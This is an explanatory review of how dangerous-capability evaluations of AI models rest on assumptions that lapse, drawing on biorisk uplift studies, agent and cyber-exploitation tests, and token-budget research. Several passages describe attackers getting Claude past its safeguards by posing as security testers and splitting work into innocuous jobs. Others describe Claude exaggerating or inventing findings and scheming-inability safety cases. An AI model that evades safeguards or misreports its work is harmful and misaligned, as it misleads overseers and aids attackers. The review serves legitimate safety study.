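# Period-bound threat-model assumptions in dangerous-capability evaluation

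## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation take for granted?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators are mostly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research or spread to other computers without human direction. Developers test their own models before release, and outside auditors and government institutes run other tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on the results when deciding whether to release a model.

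Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for dangerous-capability evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They considered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and asked separately whether a model is capable of causing such harm and whether it is inclined to. For capability, they proposed a strict rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers never intended. This rule makes a null result, in which an evaluation does not find the dangerous capability, very useful to a developer. If a model cannot do the harmful thing, nobody has to settle whether it would or whether its users mean well.

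### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with a model, by which steps and with which resources. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's means to a ladder with some rungs already in place. An amateur who has a model explain uranium enrichment still lacks centrifuges and uranium, so he stays far below the gate. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has those rungs, so the same explanations may bring it closer.

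Evaluators cannot let anyone build the weapon to test whether the model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for steps in building it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several designs. The least demanding compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that developers already consider safe. A more thorough design tests whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as novices' lack of laboratory skill. In the most demanding, novices work through a harmless imitation of a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without. This measures uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other resources, such as the internet.

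The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators vary the prompts, use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, let it compute for longer, and give it a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and instructions. With a scaffold, the model can run as an agent, repeatedly using a tool, seeing the result and deciding its next step. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model, since the aim is to match what a realistic adversary could get out of the model.

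Evaluators compare the results with a threshold. If a novice using the model still performs far below a trained virologist, developers may conclude that the bottleneck remains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a document that ties such thresholds to decisions about safeguards, further testing and release. A developer may also write a safety case, which sets out step by step, with evidence, why the risk of using a system in a given setting is low enough to accept.

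### Where the assumptions enter

A dangerous-capability evaluation relies mainly on the inference that if a model fails the tasks, it cannot do the harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, sets out three assumptions behind that inference for existing models. These are that evaluators have thought of all the serious routes to harm, that their proxy tasks are valid, and that their elicitation is adequate.

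Complete threat modelling and valid proxies both concern what evaluators test. Suppose experts think the bottleneck is inventing a new biological threat, and a model does badly at that. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the model may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Barnett and Thiergart argue that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, because otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still succeed at the task. They think this standard could be met for human misuse if evaluators understand the possible routes as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to meet it for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might take a route that no human would and that requires none of the tested skills.

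The result of an evaluation depends partly on elicitation, or how hard evaluators push a model to show what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of buffer overflows, flaws that let data spill past the memory a program has set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who stopped at 5% would have reported that the model could barely exploit these flaws.

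How much elicitation is adequate depends on who might do the harm. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and they may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the concern is a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to be as good at drawing out its abilities as the model is at using them, which is much harder.

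Even with a well-chosen and well-elicited test, evaluators still have to infer that a model cannot do something from the fact that it did not. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own, partly because the model did poorly on tests of stealth. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the statement that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the statement needed for a release decision, that the model lacks such stealth where people would actually deploy it.

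Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions for models that do not exist yet. The extra assumptions are needed because evaluators hope for early warning. They look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. If they find none, they treat a further period of development as safe. This works only if precursors exist, tests can measure them, and the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for the next round of testing to fall inside it. Google uses similar reasoning when a model stays below an alert threshold, assuming that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. Barrett and colleagues object that some of the skills in question, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, make for better products, so the developer is working to build what would undermine its own argument.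 They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of the case for safety. At the end of 2025, developers were still some way from doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 10% for setting out the assumptions its assurance processes depend on, and 0% for evidence that those processes are sufficient.

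### How much a failed test can show

These assumptions strongly affect how much an evaluator can learn from a null result. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and suppose the test never flags a safe model. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. A test that detects 90% of the dangerous models would miss 20 and return 820 null results, about 2% of which would be wrong. A test that detects only 30% would miss 140 and return 940 null results, about 15% of which would be wrong. A null result would therefore lower the estimated risk from 20% to about 2% with the first test, but only to about 15% with the second.

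If a model has a prior probability p of being dangerous and an evaluation detects danger at rate s, the probability that the model is dangerous after a null result is p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a version that allows for false alarms. A null result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the rate at which the procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model and q₀ is the rate for a safe one. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a null result provides no evidence of safety, even if q₁ is high.

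The test results show zero successes but not the detection rate, s, so the evaluator has to estimate s from assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a test catches a dangerous model only if the threat model includes the right route (97% likely), the proxy tracks it (97%) and the elicitation is good enough (96%). Multiplying these gives an s of about 90%. If the last figure drops to 32%, because users have learned to get far more out of models than the evaluators tried to, s falls to about 30%. The probability of danger then rises from 2% to 15%, even though the tasks and the score have not changed.

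Running the test again may not help either. Three null results from the 30% test would lower the probability to about 8% if the runs were independent. But if the test misses dangerous models for a reason common to all the runs, such as a missing tool, the second and third runs add no information and the probability stays at 15%. Kaur's results for benchmarks also depend on the trials being approximately independent.

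### Assumptions that expire

A period-bound assumption is one that was reasonable for the models and uses of its time but that later changes made false. For example, Shevlane and colleagues recall that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An evaluator who assumed that a malicious user could get nothing better from GPT-3 than its direct answers would have been about right at first and wrong later, even though the model had not changed.

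Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how such an error grows. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and treat the highest level a model demonstrably reaches as the evaluation's result, which can never exceed the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, with sensitivity k, the probability that the result falls short of the true level by more than a distance d is e^(−kd), so large errors are rare. But if the tests have no sensitivity above the level their designers expected models to reach, the result cannot rise past that level, and each further gain in capability adds to the error.

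Many evaluations go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with when they were run. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe how a mismatch between two parts of their testing software made it record every failed script as a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, find that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that went with them.

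A limitation that evaluators state openly differs from an assumption. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that models may have abilities nobody has noticed, that a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, and that people might trust the results too much, so nobody can fairly accuse them of overlooking these problems. But people may drop such caveats when they use a result to make a decision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as having a "limited validity time frame", because elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release. A developer who quotes the result a year later without that condition is assuming that it still holds.

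Some assumptions were unreasonable from the start. DeepMind's safety case assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Against this, Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The outage was an accident, and a defender of the premise could reply that accidents are poor evidence about sabotage. Still, it showed that one accepted change can be enough to cause severe harm, and it happened before DeepMind published its argument in 2025, so the premise was in doubt without any later change in AI.

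People can disagree about which assumptions were reasonable at the time and which never were, including the central assumption that a model that fails a test lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything. On that view, failure was never good evidence of inability. The UK's AI Security Institute is more lenient. It holds that failed tests are good evidence of inability when a system's capability is low enough, and that confidence in them should fall as results approach the thresholds. The lenient view seems the better guide to the early evaluations, because a model that does very badly at every step of a task may fall short of danger even if evaluators have greatly underestimated it. The same error matters much more once a model is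 close to being dangerous, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows how large the error can be.

A lapsed assumption does not show that the model was dangerous. Gilda and Gilda, who want every evaluation score to carry an expiry date, say that expired evidence should count as "uncertain, not disproved". In the worked example, the probability rises back towards the evaluator's starting estimate of 20%, but no higher.

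Several assumptions behind the dangerous-capability evaluations of 2023 to 2026 may hold only for that period. One is that people use a model as a chatbot, without tools. Another is that a fixed token budget, the most text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task, is large enough to show what the model can do. Rules written in those years often assumed that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is a fair guide to the danger it poses. Evaluators also assumed that a model does not recognise when it is being tested, and that the test itself is sound, including the isolated computer environment meant to contain the model.

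## What did tests of models as chatbots find, and what did tools change?

In 2023 and early 2024, evaluators who studied biological weapons mostly pictured a person who wants to cause harm but lacks the knowledge, and so puts questions to a chatbot. The chatbot supplies some of the knowledge, and the person does everything else, from buying materials to noticing mistakes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces this picture to an older idea in biosecurity, the information access threat model, in which better access to knowledge makes an attack easier to carry out.

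The picture of a model as a chatbot fitted the products of the time. It led evaluators to measure uplift against what people could do with the internet alone, since much dangerous biology is already available there. Early work lacked this comparison. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students use chatbots to plan a biological attack. Soice's team inferred that models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. But no group worked from the internet alone, so the experiment couldn't show how much the chatbots had added. Two larger studies, both published in January 2024, made that comparison.

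### Two studies of chatbots and biological weapons

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which twelve teams of three played attackers. Each team took one of four roles: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. For each role, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models that RAND did not name, in their summer 2023 versions. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Those with a model could use it only through a chat window.

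Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would score 3 rather than the average of 5.

Plans from the teams with a model averaged 3.30, and plans from the teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models had no effect. The estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve plans. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the scores are compatible with the models having lowered the average by up to about 1.2 points or raised it by up to about 0.8.

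Mouton and colleagues acknowledged other explanations for their result. Their participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, and the study's design may have kept anyone from writing a good plan. Either could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. No plan was judged satisfactory, so it is also possible that biological attacks are very hard to plan, with or without help.

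The chat logs suggest another reason. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more, but its users had to spend time getting round its safeguards and checking its answers. Because the study measured the models together with their refusals, it fairly tested what a casual user would have got in 2023 but was weak evidence of what the models could do.

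RAND added three teams partly to study differences in expertise. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they wrote two of the three worst plans. Both had a model, and RAND had no similar team working from the internet alone, so their scores cannot be used to determine whether the models helped novices. The third team was skilled at getting past refusals and wrote the best plan, which scored 5.24. RAND attributed this to careful reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. The score may be somewhat generous, since only four experts assessed the plan and they did so without the formal discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

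OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had a larger sample and a narrower task. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five written questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

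With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Completeness, which measured whether answers included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 among the experts and 0.41 among the students. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time or led to more inventive answers.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Someone who makes many comparisons will find a few large differences by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a difference would need a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

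The correction makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid announcing a drug that does not work. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, as OpenAI observed. A stricter threshold makes a test less likely to detect a dangerous model, so a null result is less reassuring. OpenAI also noted that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects.

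The design dealt with refusals for the experts by giving them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its safeguards. This difference is one reason not to attribute the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 to expertise.

Neither group's GPT-4 had any tools. OpenAI withheld web browsing and data analysis for security reasons and warned that these tools could noticeably increase the model's usefulness. It is hard to judge how much this affected the scores. Participants could browse the web themselves and bring what they found back to the conversation, so the model's lack of a browser may have made little difference. But a study of a model without tools could not show what happens when a model does part of the work itself. OpenAI was aware of that possibility, since its report begins with a hypothetical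 attacker whose model carries out steps through remotely operated laboratories.

### What readers took from the null results

Read narrowly, the RAND result was that two chatbots from summer 2023, with their refusals in place, did not detectably improve attack plans written by small teams with some research experience. Mouton and colleagues put it more broadly, writing that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of existing models as assistants, though they had not measured how far beyond and said later models would need watching. In its catalogue summary, RAND wrote that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Some of the press coverage repeated the warning about later models. DailyAI, a news site, called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton as saying that future models might close the gap.

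OpenAI's result supported a different conclusion, that GPT-4 gives at most a mild uplift in finding information. The researchers leaned towards thinking the uplift for experts was real, but said they did not know how large an increase would matter in practice.

Walsh (2024) thought both organisations had overstated their findings, as he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. RAND had tested how well people wrote plans and OpenAI had tested how well they found information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He pointed out that the same differences in score might have been statistically significant with more participants. He also objected that OpenAI gave no credit for later steps to someone who missed an early one, so a nearly complete answer could score about the same as a worthless one.

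Walsh also complained that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario. This seems too harsh, because the five questions concerned different biological agents and processes. OpenAI had separated them so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon. As a result, the study could not show whether help accumulates over a whole project. Walsh did not object to the absence of tools; in early 2024, even a careful critic could assume that testing a model meant testing a chatbot.

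The two results were later used as evidence about models in general. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published studies and concluded that "current, publicly available" models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with the internet. They cited a US national commission on biotechnology that had reached much the same view in January. They were careful in other respects, criticising the small samples and calling for research on the whole chain from an idea to the release of a pathogen. But the models behind their conclusion were no longer current. RAND had tested the models of summer 2023, and OpenAI had used the GPT-4 of June 2023. The only newer model in the comparison was Claude 3, for which Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without full details.

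Peppin and colleagues list the studies in a table with the number of participants, their expertise, the models and the findings, but not whether the models had tools. OpenAI had stated the lack of tools as a limitation of one experiment. Readers who saw the result without this limitation and applied it to models in general were assuming that tools made no difference.

Others soon read the evidence differently. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, reported that general-purpose models had made substantial advances since May 2024 in tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons, although their real-world effect remained unclear. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also a RAND publication. In conversations with three models from 2024, they found that all three gave accurate guidance for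 recovering a live virus. They argued that earlier safety assessments relied too heavily on the idea that such work requires know-how nobody can put into words.

Conversations like these show that the guidance exists. They do not measure how much the guidance improves a person's performance, which was the strength of the RAND and OpenAI designs, and they do not involve laboratory work, which later trials with novices did. Still, Brent and McKelvey used the models as chatbots, as the earlier evaluators had. If they are right, the conclusion of early 2024 would have needed revising by the end of that year even if nobody had given a model tools.

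### Agents in 2023

Some evaluators never treated models as chatbots. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, began testing GPT-4 as an agent before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The group was concerned with a different threat, a model that acts on its own. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this autonomous replication and adaptation. A system capable of it could earn money, use it to buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. Evaluators can't test for this in a chat window because the threat consists of actions.

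Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. All four could run commands on a computer and write out their reasoning before each action. Three could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of the model.

The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a language model to handle longer texts. Intermediate tasks included making a phone call through an online service, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and installing a model on a rented server. One of the hardest was obtaining a consenting student's login details with a deceptive email, and the evaluators intercepted every message.

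When an agent refused a task, a human overseer edited the refusal so that the attempt could continue, because the purpose was to find out what the agents could do, regardless of what they were inclined to do. By contrast, when a chatbot refused a request from one of RAND's teams, the team had to argue with it.

The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, all on the four easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. Agents also repeated failing commands and invented results.

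This null result was better grounded than most because Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought a system capable of replicating itself would almost certainly complete. Failing most of them was therefore evidence that an agent could not replicate itself. Barnett and Thiergart later called for proxy tasks with this property, but doubted that evaluators could ensure it for autonomous systems. Still, two of the four agents could not reliably find a number on Wikipedia, and those two were probably a long way from replicating themselves.

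The evaluators limited their conclusion to the agents they had built. They thought ordinary users of the tested models were very unlikely to build an agent near the threshold unless they could fine-tune the model (train the finished model further). They would not say the same of anyone who could fine-tune a model or write a better scaffold. They also did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, unless developers also ran evaluations during training.

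ARC Evals had some evidence for the caveat about fine-tuning. It reported that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI's further training had aimed to make the model helpful and harmless rather than a better agent. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each agent attempted each task only once. The scaffold for the early version also had to work with a shorter context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which may explain some of the difference.

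In 2023, one group of evaluators tested models with tools because it was worried about runaway systems and wanted to study their actions. Others, who were worried about biological weapons, tested models without tools and studied the advice they gave. Studying only advice probably missed little while agents still failed at nearly everything. Seeing what it could miss once agents improved requires a case where evaluators tested the same model on the same problems with and without tools.

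### The same model, with and without tools

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a suite of computer security tests for models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024). In one test, they randomly generated short programs, each with a built-in flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit the flaw. Because the programs were new, the models could not have memorised the answers.

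In the buffer-overflow tests, a model earned half a point if its input overwrote memory it should not reach and a full point if it overwrote that memory with the right value. Most models scored zero, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They expected scores to improve as models' general coding ability improved.

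Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, thought the test was limiting the models' performance. They report that the model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the answer, with no room for reasoning. Human researchers, by contrast, form a guess, try it, look at what the program did, and try again.

Meta's team knew that models had begun to use tools. Another part of the same suite consisted of 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, the component that lets a model run programs. Bhatt and colleagues included it because products increasingly came with an interpreter. They treated the interpreter as something an attacker might turn against its host, but they did not let the model use one in the exploitation tests.

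Project Zero had been building Naptime, the scaffold in Barnett and Thiergart's example, since mid-2023. It gave the model a code browser for navigating a program, the ability to run Python scripts, and a debugger, which shows what a program does as it runs. When the model reported success, the scaffold checked the claim automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand ran Meta's tests in their original form and then with Naptime, and in both cases also counted the best result from several attempts. The table gives the average scores on the buffer-overflow tests.

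| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo reached its perfect score within ten attempts with Naptime. Most of the improvement came from Naptime itself, and the rest came from allowing repeated attempts. With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.20, while a single attempt with Naptime reached 0.71.

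The score of 0.20 overstates how useful repeated attempts were without tools. Every success in those runs was partial, with the model happening to produce an input of about the right length. More attempts would have raised the score without producing a working exploit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many they allowed.

Besides providing tools, Naptime let the model reason at length and respond to the results of earlier steps, and the experiment did not separate these effects. One attempt of up to 16 steps also uses far more computation than one short answer, which may explain some of the gain. The volume of output alone is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because 20 separate answers achieved so little.

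Naptime hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 with the tools and 0.19 without them after 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such an environment, because it has to chain several tools together without losing track of the task. This helps explain why an evaluator could have found that leaving out tools made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet been badly wrong to leave them out for the next generation, GPT-4 Turbo.

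The weaker models' results may again reflect a limit of the elicitation rather than of the models, because the prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report one.

The gains were also smaller on harder problems. In another set of Meta's tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Project Zero found that many of these programs had an unintended and much easier solution, removed it, and ran the tests again. With better crash detection but no Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt and 0.32 after 20. With Naptime, it scored 0.32 and 0.55. The tools made little difference to a single attempt and helped mainly when the model could start over several times. Longer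 attempts also helped, at least for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the uncorrected tests.

Glazunov and Brand did not think a perfect score on the buffer-overflow tests showed a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities, although Meta's researchers had written that models able to solve their challenges reliably would have made one. Each test contains a flaw that the model knows how to reach, whereas much of the difficulty in real work lies in deciding where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work.

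Meta's conclusion about the models of early 2024 may therefore have been correct, even though the scores behind it were far too low. But the test was less useful as a warning. Because it required models to answer without reasoning or tools, it could easily have missed them becoming good enough to disrupt computer security.

A later experiment came closer to real work. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) gathered 14 real flaws in web software, all published after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version they used. They reproduced the flaws on isolated systems and did not tell the agents what to look for. One agent explored the site and made a plan, another decided which specialist agents to call on, and each specialist tried one kind of attack.

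With GPT-4, this team of agents succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. A single GPT-4 agent also had tools, but the team's success rate was 4.3 times as high on single attempts and twice as high over five. The researchers suggest that a single agent struggles because it fills its limited context quickly and has difficulty switching to another kind of attack once it has committed to one.

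Each of the 14 flaws counts for about seven percentage points, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Using more agents did not always help. A general-purpose system of several agents exploited none of the flaws, and when Zhu and colleagues called their specialist agents at random, single-attempt success fell to about a thirteenth of its previous level. The open-weight models they tried also exploited none. To judge what attackers could do with a model, an evaluator has to consider how well they would organise agents that run on it, as well as which tools they would provide.

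### Agents in the hands of attackers

These experiments left open whether real attackers would make the same effort, but by 2025 some did. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), Anthropic reported a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to make and sell ransomware. In that summer's cases, people still directed the intrusions closely.

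A few weeks later, Anthropic detected an operation in which the human operators did much less. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group had built a framework in which Claude divided the operation into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of itself. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

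Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, faster than anyone could type questions into a chat window.

The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools. They wrote the software that connected those tools to the model, much as Project Zero had connected GPT-4 Turbo to a debugger. People chose the targets and made the important decisions, and the model did most of the remaining work. The threat model of early 2024, in which a model advises and a person acts, does not describe this operation.

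The evidence is limited because it comes from one company, Anthropic, which can observe only the use of its own models and inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests. The attackers broke into few of their targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

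ARC Evals had seen the same weakness in 2023, when agents failed tasks because they invented names and email addresses. In the espionage campaign, the operators had to check what Claude told them, which slowed them down but did not stop them. A test of agents working alone can therefore underestimate what they can do for people who supervise them and correct their errors.

Anthropic has since analyzed a larger group of offenders, 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, meaning how they arranged models and tools to work together, rather than for technical skill. Threat models that sort attackers into novices and experts, as OpenAI's 2024 study did, have no good category for a person with modest skills in the field and a good scaffold.

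Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, reports that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. The report also covers biological misuse, and according to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic described these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse, so they cannot show how common such operations are. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities are concerned mainly with the most capable attackers, who in computer security were using agents by the autumn of 2025.

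## How much capability does a fixed token budget hide?

An agent works on a task until it finishes, gives up or reaches a limit set by the evaluators. The limit may apply to the tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and writes, the turns it takes, the time it runs or the money it spends. An agent needs such a limit far more than a chatbot that gives a single answer, because a stuck agent can keep issuing commands indefinitely, and the evaluators pay for every token.

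A shared token limit also makes results comparable. If one model gets 2 million tokens per task and another gets 20 million, the second may score higher only because of its budget. But evaluators count a run that hits the limit as a failure, whether the agent was unable to do the task or just hadn't finished. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of ability is therefore assuming that a larger budget would have changed it little.

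### When small budgets did little harm

For several years, it was reasonable to assume that a fixed token budget hid little capability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that many earlier models stopped making progress soon after they started a task. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly added cost without improving results.

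*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models on two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. In these security puzzles, the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. One of them often ran out of tokens on the harder set, but it did no better when the evaluators gave it more. In 29% of its runs it issued the identical command at least three times in a row, and in 55% it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. An agent that behaves like this will use up any budget, so evaluators cannot conclude that a cap is too low just because agents keep hitting it.

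### The change in November 2025

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private computer-security tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run to make room in the model's context for more work.

The newer models succeeded more often with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, and they solved tasks that no model had solved before. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The older models also gained from larger budgets, but less. An average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

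AISI acknowledges that it made too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's. The second problem seems smaller, because old and new models used the same type of scaffold and only the new ones kept improving for so long.

In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would succeed about 10% of the time at 4 million tokens, 16% at 8 million, 21% at 16 million and 27% at 32 million.

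An evaluator who tested only at 2 million tokens would have reported a 5% success rate. If a developer had decided that a 20% success rate would call for stronger safeguards, the model would have appeared to be well below that threshold, even though it would have reached 20% at about 14 million tokens.

The evaluator could have found a warning in the timing of the successes in the same runs, which a report of the final percentage leaves out. If the line also holds below 2 million tokens, it reaches zero at about 1 million. That would mean nearly all the successes came in the second half of the budget, and the model had only just begun to succeed when its tokens ran out.

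### How to build a capability curve

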